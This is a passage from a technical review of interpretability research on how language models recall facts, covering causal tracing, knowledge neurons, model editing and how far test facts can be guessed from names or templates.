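Across all prompts, subject heads supply 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP modules at the last token 30%. These figures leave out several components that lower that logit. Removing any of the four direct contributions worsened predictions for every relation tested, but by very different amounts. For example, removing the relation heads increased the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 710% for a landmark's country and by 11% for a food's main nutrient. For the two relations they checked in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues also found all three kinds of head.

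The percentages depend on which wrong answers the right answer is compared with. A relation head that raises the scores of "Italy" and "Spain" equally helps the model choose "Italy" over "Rome" or "ancient", but not over "Spain". Relation heads and the MLP modules at the last token are therefore essential if recall includes working out that the answer should be a country, but they contribute much less than their combined 54% suggests if recall only means picking the right country from among countries.

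The contributions also have to add up, because a transformer's logits are sums by design. A more informative test is whether one source of evidence contributes as much without the other. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) runs such a test on facts that change with time. In a prompt such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", information about the year can reach the last token through the subject's tokens or directly. Niwa and colleagues opened each path alone and then both together, and measured the right answer's lead over the answer for a different year.

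The separate gains from the two paths would add up to more than the joint gain if the paths duplicated each other, and to less if each needed the other. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the sum was within 5% of the joint gain, and in a fourth it was 7% below. The subject path's share of the combined gain depended on the relation. It was 64–75% for political and other positions, but only 20–46% for sports teams. These results are better evidence than attribution alone that the paths contribute independently. But they come from a single English dataset in which the year always comes first, and they concern how the model uses the year, not how it combines a subject with a relation.

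### Damaging the relation instead of the subject

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing on 1,207 facts in GPT-2 XL, but added the noise to the relation's words, in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*. They found strong effects in the early layers at the relation's words, in the late layers at the last token, and in the middle attention layers at the last noisy token. When they repeated the severing test, freezing the MLP modules changed the effects in the early and middle layers, much as it had with a noisy subject. Freezing attention also changed the effects at around layers 10 to 20, which Meng and colleagues had not seen with a noisy subject.

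Wei and colleagues concluded that attention modules store knowledge about relations. They repeated the claim in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (2024), which covers GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and again traces 1,207 facts. The results are so similar that the two papers probably count as one experiment. They differ slightly on depth, because the later paper links relations to "mid-to-upper" attention layers, while the earlier paper's layers 10 to 20 are in the lower half of GPT-2 XL.

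In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave MLP modules the larger role. They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and ran further tests on GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Both MLP and attention modules had their largest effects at the last relation token. Averaged over all layers, the effect there was 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. In Llama-2 it was only 0.06, compared with at most 0.02 elsewhere, so the differences between positions in that model were very small.

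Liu and colleagues then examined what the state at the last relation token contained. They adapted Geva and colleagues' attributes rate to count matches with 200 possible answers for each relation instead of words about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the rate rose until about layer 36 of 48. Blocking MLP modules reduced it far more than blocking attention. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the leading words at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi". This fits well with Chughtai and colleagues' finding, made with a different model and method, that MLP modules at the last token promote a whole class of answers.

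The disagreement over attention may be smaller than it looks. Attention has to bring information about the subject and the relation to the last token, so blocking or freezing it can impair recall even if it stores no facts. Wei and colleagues' results show that attention matters when the relation is noisy, but they are weak evidence that the knowledge is in its weights.

The position of the effect is also less informative than it seems. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the last relation token is the last token of the whole prompt, where the model has to assemble its answer anyway. When the subject comes first, noise in the later words can't change the states at the subject, so restoring those states has no effect, however much the model recalls there. Finding no effect at the subject when noise is added to the relation is therefore no evidence against the early site.

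### Why damaging only the subject misses these contributions

Ordinary causal tracing has the opposite blind spot. As a simplification, suppose that the logit of the right answer $o$ is the sum of a subject part and a relation part:

$$z(o)=S(o)+R(o).$$

Noise in the subject lowers $S(o)$ to $S_*(o)$, and restoring a state brings it back up to $S'(o)$. The relation's words stay clean throughout, so the change in the logit is

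$$\big[S'(o)+R(o)\big]-\big[S_*(o)+R(o)\big]=S'(o)-S_*(o).$$

The relation part cancels out, so the change in the logit would be the same whether that part were zero or larger than the subject part. Causal tracing usually measures probabilities, which do depend on $R(o)$, but it cannot attribute any of the effect to the relation. The right answer also keeps some of its probability when the subject is noisy. This remainder may come partly from relation words that narrow down the possible answers, and partly from subject information that survived the noise.

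Recall can also draw on several parts of a prompt. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers, which the model lists one after another. Adding noise to the subject and to the earlier answers in separate runs showed that both contribute substantially, with peak recoveries in probability of about 0.55 or more.

Experiments without noise also show that the relation's words matter. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), blocking the last token's attention to either the subject or the relation's words at layers 10 to 20 caused large drops in performance. Popovič and Färber trained simple classifiers to tell five relations apart from the output of attention heads just before the object. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers were right 91% of the time using the heads' full output, but only 65% using just the part read from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20%.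 These results show where the relation signal is available, but don't establish that it affects the answer.

### What the shared-site view can absorb

Supporters of a shared site can accept much of this, because an early site for looking up subjects is compatible with several components at the last token. Meng and colleagues' hypothesis covers how a model recalls properties of the subject and leaves the selection of one property to later steps. In Geva and colleagues' three-step account, the relation's words also play a role in extraction. Chughtai and colleagues accept that early MLP modules enrich the subject's state, since their subject heads and mixed heads read from it.

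The two views differ on what the relation's words contribute. If the subject's state supplies all the evidence and the relation only selects from it, heads should extract different information from the subject when the question changes. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few such cases, all involving countries. They argue that the relation mostly adds its own evidence for a class of answers, while subject heads keep extracting properties that are irrelevant to the question.

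Newer evidence gives selection a larger role. Niwa and colleagues found that changing the relation had a far larger effect than changing the year on how the last token's attention to the subject was divided among heads. When they removed what was read from the subject by the heads whose attention to it depended most on the relation, the model's top answer changed in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for randomly chosen heads with similar contributions. So the relation's words probably both add evidence for a class of answers and affect which heads read the subject.

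### What the view implies for differences between relations

If several mechanisms contribute to recall, most relations should use the same kinds of component but in different proportions. Relations with similar answers, such as a landmark's country and a person's country, should share more attention heads than relations with dissimilar answers, such as a landmark's country and a food's main nutrient.

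The number of possible answers should matter too. Suppose the relation's words narrow the answer down to $n$ equally likely candidates. Without information from the subject, the right answer then has a probability of $1/n$, which is about 14% for seven continents and 0.1% for a thousand surnames. Noise in the subject should therefore leave more of the original probability intact for continents, and the answer for surnames should depend almost entirely on the subject.

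If the additive account is right, knocking out one mechanism should usually weaken recall without abolishing it, and the most damaging knockout should vary by relation. A relation whose recall didn't suffer when researchers blocked everything except the subject's contribution would be an exception. If most relations behaved that way, the simpler view of a shared site would be enough. The additive account is otherwise hard to refute, since almost any set of proportions is compatible with it. A stronger test would be to predict the proportions for a new relation from the number of possible answers and the heads that similar relations use, and then measure them.

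## The view that these maps do not show where knowledge is stored

Some critics accept Meng and colleagues' finding that restoring a module at the early site brings the answer back, but they dispute that this shows the module's weights store the fact. Their objection depends on the difference between carrying, computing and storing a fact.

A state carries a fact if later parts of the network can get the answer from it. A module computes the answer if later layers can read the answer from the state it puts out but not from the state it takes in. Weights store a fact if they would have to be different if the fact were different. For example, if GPT-J had been trained on text from a world where the Space Needle stood in Rome and all else was the same, the weights that store the Space Needle's location are the ones that would have changed.

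Restoring a single state tests whether that state carries the answer. Meng and colleagues froze the MLP modules in their severing test, and the result is evidence that those modules compute something needed to produce the answer. Neither test compares models that learned different facts, so neither directly tests where facts are stored.

### An MLP that selects an answer without storing it

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that a small transformer can recall any number of facts with an MLP that stores none of them. Their toy problem has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation $r$ gives subject $i$ an answer $g_r(i)$ from a pool of $N$ answers that all relations share.

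Every possible answer $a$ has a code $v_a$, a list of $6\log_2 N$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The construction puts the facts in the subject embeddings, by stacking the codes of all the subject's answers. The embedding of relation $j$ contains only its number:

$$x_i = \big(v_{g_1(i)},\,\dots,\,v_{g_R(i)},\,0\big), \qquad r_j = \big(0,\,\dots,\,0,\,j\big).$$

Attention adds the two embeddings, so the MLP receives the whole stack along with the number $j$. For each block $\ell$ of the stack it computes a penalty $f_\ell(j) = 2\,|j-\ell|$, which is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for every other. It then outputs

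$$h = \sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \Big( \big[v_{g_\ell(i)} - f_\ell(j)\big]_+ - \big[-v_{g_\ell(i)} - f_\ell(j)\big]_+ \Big),$$

where the penalty comes off every entry and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. In the requested block the penalty is 0 and the code passes through unchanged. In the other blocks, subtracting 2 or more from entries of $\pm1$ leaves only negative numbers, which become zero.

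Suppose a subject has two relations, with codes shortened to two entries, $(+1,-1)$ for its city and $(-1,-1)$ for its language. If the prompt specifies relation 2, the language, the city block gets a penalty of 2 and becomes zero, and the output is the language code, $(-1,-1)$. Changing the subject's city would change its embedding but none of the MLP's weights.

When this model is traced, noise in the subject's embedding garbles the stack, and the answer is lost. The clean output of the MLP is exactly the answer's code, and the model computes its prediction from that output, so restoring it fully recovers the answer. The severing test is also positive, because restoring the clean embedding has no effect while the MLP is frozen at its corrupted output. Both tests would point to the MLP for every relation, although all of the facts are in the embeddings. Two relations with similar maps may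 therefore share a selector rather than a store.

Training can produce models of this type. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. They then froze the MLP, drew new random facts and set the subject embeddings to encode them. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions. In a control with the same architecture, they kept the embeddings at random values during training, so the facts had to go into the other weights. Those models could also memorize all the facts, but for 16 relations they needed embeddings of 512 numbers instead of 128, and transfer to new facts fell to near chance.

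The toy model may not resemble a trained language model, and it clearly differs from one in two ways. First, "The Space Needle" has no single embedding in GPT-J, so other weights must hold at least some of the information specific to the building. Second, the selector needs the relation, which is not yet available at the early site when the subject comes first in the sentence. A selector of this type is more plausible at the last token of the prompt.

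The evidence from pretrained models is also weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict answers from the subject's states in five language models of up to about 14 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the average of one over the right answer's rank, so a perfect score is 1. When the subjects were people, the score rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. Some of the information is therefore available before any MLP has run, but the layers above either add more or make it easier to read. The probes can't show which, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for pretrained models is only correlational.

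The construction therefore describes the early site poorly, but it does show that restoring activations at a site can recover a fact that is not stored there. A milder version could still be true of real models, in which the MLP modules at "le" convert information from lower layers into a form that attention can use. Ruling that out would take an experiment that changes the facts and finds which weights have to change with them.

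### Grammar under the same methods

If localization methods find where facts are stored, they should give a different result for something that isn't a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* by applying the methods to grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "this" and "these". They were mainly challenging a 2022 proposal by Damai Dai and colleagues that a model expresses each fact through a few "knowledge neurons" in its MLP modules.

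The method scores a neuron by raising its activity from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right word:

$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma .$$

A neuron counts if its score is at least 20% of the highest score in a large enough share of the prompts, initially 70%. Niu and colleagues traced grammatical number in BERT, a model from 2018, to two neurons. One was identified for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the other for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Neither was identified for any noun in the other group.

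Switching off the plural neuron made "these", "two" and "several" less likely, as expected of a neuron for grammatical number. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often precedes plurals but can also precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of word co-occurrence rather than knowledge. Switching off the neurons also changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases, so the choice must depend mostly on other components.

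To compare grammar with facts, they measured how similar the neuron scores are across prompts. They scaled each of $n$ score patterns to length 1, stacked them in a matrix and took its largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n-1}.$$

Identical patterns score 1 and completely unrelated ones score 0. The facts came from 34 ParaRel relations, and the grammar came from different types of determiner-noun agreement.

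| Model | Similarity, grammar | Similarity, facts | Neurons found, grammar | Neurons found, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 | 1.9–9.8 | 0.2–29.0 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.1–1.3 | 1.5–42.1 |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 | 3.4–4.9 | 0.0–18.1 |

In BERT and LLaMA-2, the scores for grammar fall within the range of scores for facts, as Niu and colleagues argue. But in GPT-2, every factual relation scores higher than every type of grammatical agreement.

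The scores for individual relations call for more caution. For BERT and GPT-2, the published neuron counts are in order as text rather than as numbers (1.512 comes before 10.462, which comes before 2.008), and the relation codes beside them are also in alphabetical order. This is very unlikely to be chance, and most likely someone sorted the counts separately from the relations. Such an error would not change the ranges, but the count listed for "native language" may belong to another relation. The LLaMA-2 scores are not ordered this way. They range from 0.16 for who owns something to 0.80 for where a group was formed, with 0.30 for a musician's instrument and 0.41 for native language. If these scores are right, the model uses the same neurons considerably more consistently for some relations than for others.

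Niu and colleagues also ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. For grammatical agreement, they did not find a division between an early site dominated by MLP modules and a late site dominated by attention. They add that many factual traces also lack this division, including one of Meng and colleagues' own, in which MLP modules matter at both sites.

Their averages over many prompts are less persuasive. The two sites were visible for place of birth, the only factual relation they averaged, with a weaker MLP effect at the late site. But the largest average MLP effect was about 0.0001 percentage points, compared with 6.6 in Meng and colleagues' mixed sample. Even the largest effect of restoring a whole state was below 0.0002 points. Restoring the final state at the last token always undoes the damage completely, so the noise can have removed hardly any probability. GPT-2 XL almost certainly wasn't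 recalling most of these birthplaces, so the map is weak evidence about recall.

The average for subject-verb agreement has the same problem. MLP effects peaked in layers 30 to 35, later than the attention effects at about layer 25. This reverses the order for facts, but the MLP peak was only about 0.0004 points. Determiner-noun agreement gave a usable effect of about 1.5 points and no division between the early and late sites. In those prompts, however, only an adjective separates the determiner from the missing noun (as in "Rebecca was criticizing these good"), so the two sites are almost next to each other.

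People who think these modules store facts can also accept that the same modules handle grammar. Being plural is a property of "horses", much as being in Seattle is a property of the Space Needle, and a module that looks up properties of words could well supply both. The neuron results are good evidence that these methods don't pick out facts specifically, but much weaker evidence that the modules contain no facts.

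### Edits that fail to carry over

Niu and colleagues had a second reason for denying that MLP weights hold knowledge. They used ROME, the editing method from Meng and colleagues' first study, which rewrites one MLP matrix at the early site. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" rather than "Italy". If an edit changes the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras to linguistics, the model should be more likely to call him a linguist than a philosopher.

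At least 96% of the edits worked on the original prompt. Across 234 edits of one capital relation and 703 of the other, the reversed statement changed to match in only 24–25% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 33–34% in LLaMA-2. When an edit changed a person's field, their occupation changed to match in 52% and 58% of 568 cases.

The reversal failures are less damaging than they look, because Meng and colleagues' account already predicts a store that works in only one direction. The occupation test is harder to explain away, because both prompts have the same subject. ROME may raise the score of one word without replacing the property behind it, which would be a fault in the edit and not necessarily in the map. Hase and colleagues found that tracing poorly predicts which layers are best to edit, which raises a similar problem.

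### One fact, several sets of parameters

A map that gives each fact one location also assumes that the fact is stored in only one place. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argued that assigning each fact to a few neurons may be too rigid, and proposed localizing queries instead. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model uses the same parameters when the format of a question changes. They used five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, a landmark's country, a company's headquarters and a musician's instrument. The formats included sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

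They first followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025. Let $E(f,t)$ be the stage at which the model first reliably gives fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the stage at which it first gives $f$ in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the stage at which it can handle format $t$ at all. If all formats drew on one store, then

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\, E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

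OLMo-3-7B could handle the multiple-choice format after about 99,000 training steps. Any fact it could already complete in a sentence by then should therefore also have been available in multiple choice. This prediction failed for 47.9% of 1,031 fact-format pairs, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters.

Some of these failures have a simpler cause, since recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. Facts that emerged in multiple choice or its negative version ("which is not the capital") transferred to formats other than true-or-false only 3–42% of the time, compared with 40–90% for facts that emerged in formats where the model produces the answer.

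Elhelo and colleagues then searched four models for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons tied to one fact in one format. Switching off a set had to damage that answer, and copying its activity into a prompt with the subject blanked out had to restore it. Neither step was supposed to affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the sets reduced accuracy on the target by 29–89% and on everything else by at most 8%. Copying their activity recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy.

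These components matter, but the search could not have found a shared store. It penalized any component that other formats also needed, so it would have excluded MLP modules that supplied the capital of France to every format. The copying test has the same limitation as causal tracing, because the copied activity comes from a clean run and may carry information that a shared module retrieved earlier. Elhelo and colleagues caution that other parameters may contribute to the fact.

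Their test of step-by-step reasoning is also consistent with a shared store. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the components for a landmark's country in one format reduced accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Evidently the model could still recall many of the facts in another way. Several separate copies of the facts would explain this, but so would a single store that the model can access through several pathways.

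### Facts that are present but don't come out

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two possibilities by controlling what a model learned. They trained one copy of a small model, Pythia-410M, on facts written only as statements, and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on new facts, all written as statements. When tested in the original wording, both copies recalled at least 98% of the new facts for each of five relations. Their recall differed greatly on two forms that neither had seen, a list entry ("- Capital of X:") and a statement cut off by a colon ("The capital of X:").

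| Relation | List, statements only | List, five forms | Colon, statements only | Colon, five forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.2% | 97.0% | 20.0% | 99.6% |
| Currency | 0.4% | 98.9% | 38.8% | 99.9% |
| Population | 3.8% | 99.1% | 27.6% | 99.4% |
| Founder | 0.1% | 98.9% | 29.9% | 99.8% |
| Birth year | 34.4% | 98.2% | 52.2% | 98.9% |

The facts were in the weights of both copies. In a version of the experiment with capitals alone, Jang and colleagues gave the copy trained on statements a prompt in the list form, and replaced its state just before the answer with the state from the statement form. Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. It still reached 95.1% with a state from a different country's prompt, and 94.6% with one from a prompt about currency. Restoring a state can therefore bring back an answer that the state does not contain.

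That result doesn't transfer directly to the early site. Meng and colleagues' noise removes the identity of the subject, so any state that undoes the damage must contain information about that subject. Jang and colleagues also found no effect when they replaced the state at the subject's name. The models were small, and the facts were artificial. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from 2024, already answered 60% of the list prompts without help. Still, the experiment gives defenders of a single store a good answer to Elhelo and colleagues. A model that fails to give a fact in a new format may have stored it but not yet learned to retrieve it that way.

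## Whether the test facts can be guessed from names and wording

A model can complete "The native language of Jean Marais is" with "French" even if it has learned nothing about Marais, a French actor, because Jean is a common French name. Tracing studies keep the prompts that a model answers correctly, so they include correct guesses as well as recalled facts. If guesses are common, an averaged map partly shows how models guess. Two relations could then have different maps just because the answers to one are easier to guess.

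### Three surface cues

The simplest cue is a subject name that contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by", where the answer is "Fiat". Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found this flaw in 12% of LAMA's factual questions and in 81% of those about manufacturers.

A person's name is a subtler cue. Poerner and colleagues asked BERT-base for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It gave French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. The wrong answer for Ceccaldi is more informative than the correct one for Marais, because a guess from his Italian-sounding name would produce the same error.

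The wording of the template can also favour one answer whatever the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured this by giving BERT-large sentences such as "… was born in …", with both the subject and the answer blank, and recording the probability it gave each answer. They then compared these probabilities with BERT's predictions for real subjects. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, so the template alone is a fairly good predictor of BERT's answers.

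Cao and colleagues also built a version of LAMA, called WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA but 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. The five most common answers to each WIKI-UNI relation covered less than 8% of the facts on average, but the five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52% of its predictions. A template with the wrong meaning can even score well. When asked where a person had worked, BERT got 40% of LAMA's answers right with the template "was born in" and 11% with "used to work in", because the places it tends to predict after "was born in" happen to match the answer list.

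Poerner and colleagues wrote filters for the first two cues. One deletes a question if the answer appears inside the subject's name. The other prompts BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of a person's name is common, and deletes the question if the right answer is among the top three predictions. How much survived varied greatly between relations, as BERT-base's scores show.

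| Relation | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 85.6% | 31.4% |
| Named after | 645 | 160 | 61.6% | 5.0% |
| Native language | 977 | 415 | 72.2% | 45.8% |
| Place of birth | 944 | 728 | 21.1% | 9.8% |
| Capital of | 234 | 218 | 73.9% | 74.8% |
| Instrument | 949 | 949 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

For native language, these figures imply that BERT got about 92% of the deleted questions right. The drop to 45.8% somewhat understates BERT's factual recall, because the filter removes people whose names suggest the right language and keeps people like Ceccaldi, whose names suggest a wrong one. This makes the remaining questions harder than a set with neutral names would be. The steady score for capitals doesn't prove that BERT recalls them, because the name filter only works on people and neither filter checks for template bias.

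The name cue also works on models more recent than BERT. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini picked the right nationality out of 99 for 75.9% of names, compared with about 1% for random guessing. Some of that score may come from recognizing real people, but a simple classifier that learned only from letter sequences reached 48.1%, and it got the continent right 77% of the time. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) comes closer to separating the name cue from recognition of real people. Language models inferred the ethnicity of American voters from their names, and they remained accurate for invented names and for people who first registered after the models' training data ended.

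### How much of CounterFact is guessable

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked for these cues in the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. To detect template bias, they replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and flagged the fact if the model's original answer was among the ten most likely next tokens. To detect name bias, they asked the model where the name was common and again checked whether the original answer was in the top ten. They found no overlap between subjects and answers.

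Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 facts, or 42%: 335 for template bias only, 155 for name bias only, and 20 for both. They also counted each subject's Wikipedia page views for 2019, since models are worse at facts that rarely occur in their training text. They considered a model unlikely to have memorized a fact if its subject had fewer than 1,000 views, which was the case for 365 facts.

The 510 and the 365 can't simply be added, because 172 facts are in both groups.

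| Page views of the subject | Cue found | No cue found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| Total | 510 | 671 | 1,181 |

The remaining 28 facts have no page-view figure. In all, 703 facts (58%) have a cue, an obscure subject or both. Another 478 (40%) are likely cases of exact recall, meaning right answers that come from the stored fact.

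The figure of 478 is a rough estimate and could be too high or too low. A flag shows that a cue was available, not that the model used it. For example, GPT-2 XL completes the flagged prompt "MacApp, a product created by" with "Apple". The model may be biased towards "Apple" for any product and also have stored the fact that Apple made MacApp. The top-ten rule is especially strict for relations with few possible answers, since a list of ten tokens can hold all seven continents. But the filters also miss some cues. CounterFact supplies only one prompt per fact for this set, so Saynova and colleagues couldn't check whether the model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded, and some of the 478 may be lucky guesses.

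In the table, the filters found a cue in 47% of the obscure facts and 41% of the popular ones. If GPT-2 XL has not memorized the obscure facts, it must have got them right some other way, and cues should be much more common among them than among the popular ones. So the filters miss many cues, page views are a poor guide to what the model has memorized, or both. Saynova and colleagues take the first view and use page views to catch what the filters miss.

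Removing the flagged facts also changes which relations are left. The name filter applied to 205 facts about people and flagged 175 of them, or 85% (Saynova and colleagues give 92.5%, which doesn't match their counts). At most 30 remain, so a cleaned CounterFact has hardly any facts about native language or citizenship.

Saynova and colleagues compared the audit with how far adding noise to the subject lowers each answer's probability. For 22 facts the noise made the answer more likely, and 18 of these had template bias. For another 37 it removed less than 40% of the probability. Some of these prompts practically contain the answer, such as one that ends "plays the sport of ice" and continues with "hockey". They arose because Meng and colleagues let the model keep generating text until it reached the answer. In eight cases the generated text included a "not", so GPT-2 XL was marked correct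 for "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the French". Across all 1,209 facts, template bias went with a smaller proportional drop in the answer's probability (a rank correlation of −0.41). This is independent support for the template filter, because the filter doesn't use the effect of noise.

### Four ways to complete a sentence

To study the cases separately, Saynova and colleagues built PRISM, a set of datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models from 2023 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model has its own dataset because models differ in what they know and which cues they follow. PRISM covers seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, the place where an organization formed, and capital-of. Each relation has several templates that begin with the subject and end with the answer. Saynova and colleagues left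 out relations with a lot of overlap or very lopsided answers.

They sorted predictions into four scenarios using three criteria. The first is whether the model is completing a fact at all, which requires an answer of the right type, such as a place when the fact is a birthplace. The second is whether the prediction is confident, meaning it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. The third is whether the prediction depends on a surface cue.

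- **Generic language modelling:** the model continues an ordinary Wikipedia sentence in which the next word is not a name or a number.
- **Guesswork:** the subject is real but has at most 1,000 page views, and the answer appears in the top three for only one paraphrase. The answer may be wrong.
- **Surface cue:** the subject is an invented name that Wikidata doesn't contain, the prediction is confident, and the filters find exactly one type of cue.
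- **Exact recall:** the subject is real and has more than 1,000 views, and the prediction is confident, correct and free of any cue the filters can detect.

| Scenario | Example from GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Walker added an immense amount of material to the … (book) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in … (Russia; in fact Berlin) | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
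| Surface cue | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of … (Ukraine) | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of … (Singapore) | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

The counts are numbers of prompts, and one fact can supply several prompts. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts, compared with 580 and 601 facts for the Llama models. Prompts about the same subject have much in common, so the GPT-2 XL set contains far less independent evidence than its size suggests.

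### What tracing and knockouts show for each scenario

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts per scenario and measured the fraction of the lost probability that each state restored. They also repeated Geva and colleagues' knockouts of the last token's attention. The percentages below are the largest falls in the answer's probability in GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Where restoring states has most effect | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
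|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | MLP modules in the middle layers, last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | late layers, last token of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Surface cue | no position stands out | no fall | about 20% |
| Generic | late layers, last token of the prompt | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall has the clear MLP peak at the early site. Its effect at the last token is also much smaller than that of guesswork or generic text, so Saynova and colleagues suggest that a large peak there may mean the model is not recalling a fact. The Llama 2 maps support these conclusions.

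This partly supports Meng and colleagues' account. The early site stands out most clearly on the facts that GPT-2 XL most probably recalls, and it is absent from ordinary text, where there is no fact to look up. The knockouts also support the account, since exact recall depends more on the subject, and less on the words around it, than Geva and colleagues' average of about 60% suggested.

The trouble is what happens when the scenarios are mixed. Saynova and colleagues traced 330 cases of exact recall together with 340 surface-cue cases and 330 guesses, and the average again had its main MLP peak at the early site. Two-thirds of the sample did not clearly show that peak. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that restoring the early site recovers a fraction $E$ of the lost probability when the model recalls a fact and $C$ when it guesses, and that it guesses in a share $g$ of cases. The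 average is then

$$M = (1-g)\,E + g\,C.$$

With invented values of $E = 0.30$, $C = 0.03$ and $g = 0.67$, the average is about 0.12. This is less than half the height of the exact-recall peak, but it is still a peak, because the guesses add a little at that position rather than cancelling it. If the effects are not divided by the total effect, exact recall accounts for even more of the average, probably because models tend to be more confident about those answers.

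Saynova and colleagues show that a mixture like theirs would give averages much like the published CounterFact ones, but they don't claim that the published averages come from such a mixture.

The flat result for surface cues averages two different effects. When Saynova and colleagues separated the two main cues, blocking attention to the subject raised the probability of answers based on the template and slightly lowered the probability of answers based on the name. The first effect makes sense, because a model that would output "Canada" for anyone doesn't depend on the name "Balo Windhair". It is harder to explain why name-based answers depended so little on the name, and Saynova and colleagues leave that question open.

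They also tested whether the scenario can be identified from a single trace. A small neural network, given the restoration effects at three token positions, picked the right scenario out of four for 73–78% of held-out prompts, depending on the model. Traces clearly differ between scenarios, but they also overlap. For GPT-2 XL, the network misclassified 52 of 250 exact-recall cases as surface-cue cases. The exact-recall set covers only 191 facts, so the network's training data probably included other prompts about many of the test facts, which would inflate its score.

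### Whether guessing explains the difference

PRISM doesn't show that the 510 flagged facts in CounterFact don't use the early site, because PRISM's surface-cue and exact-recall sets differ in more than the presence of a cue.

The biggest difference is that PRISM's surface-cue subjects are invented. No model can have stored anything about Serok Nuvrome, so a lookup at the early site can't retrieve anything, whether or not the name sounds Ukrainian. Jean Marais's language can be guessed from his name, but he is also a well-known actor, so a model might look him up anyway. PRISM pairs invented subjects that have a cue with real, popular subjects that have none, and leaves out real, popular subjects with a cue, like Marais. CounterFact has 338 such cases, two-thirds of all the facts that the filters flagged.

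There is direct evidence that models represent unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state down into a large set of directions, only a few of them active at once. At the last token of a name, one direction was active almost only for familiar names and another almost only for unfamiliar ones. The same two directions worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. In the smaller Gemma model, the direction for unfamiliar names is active for the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

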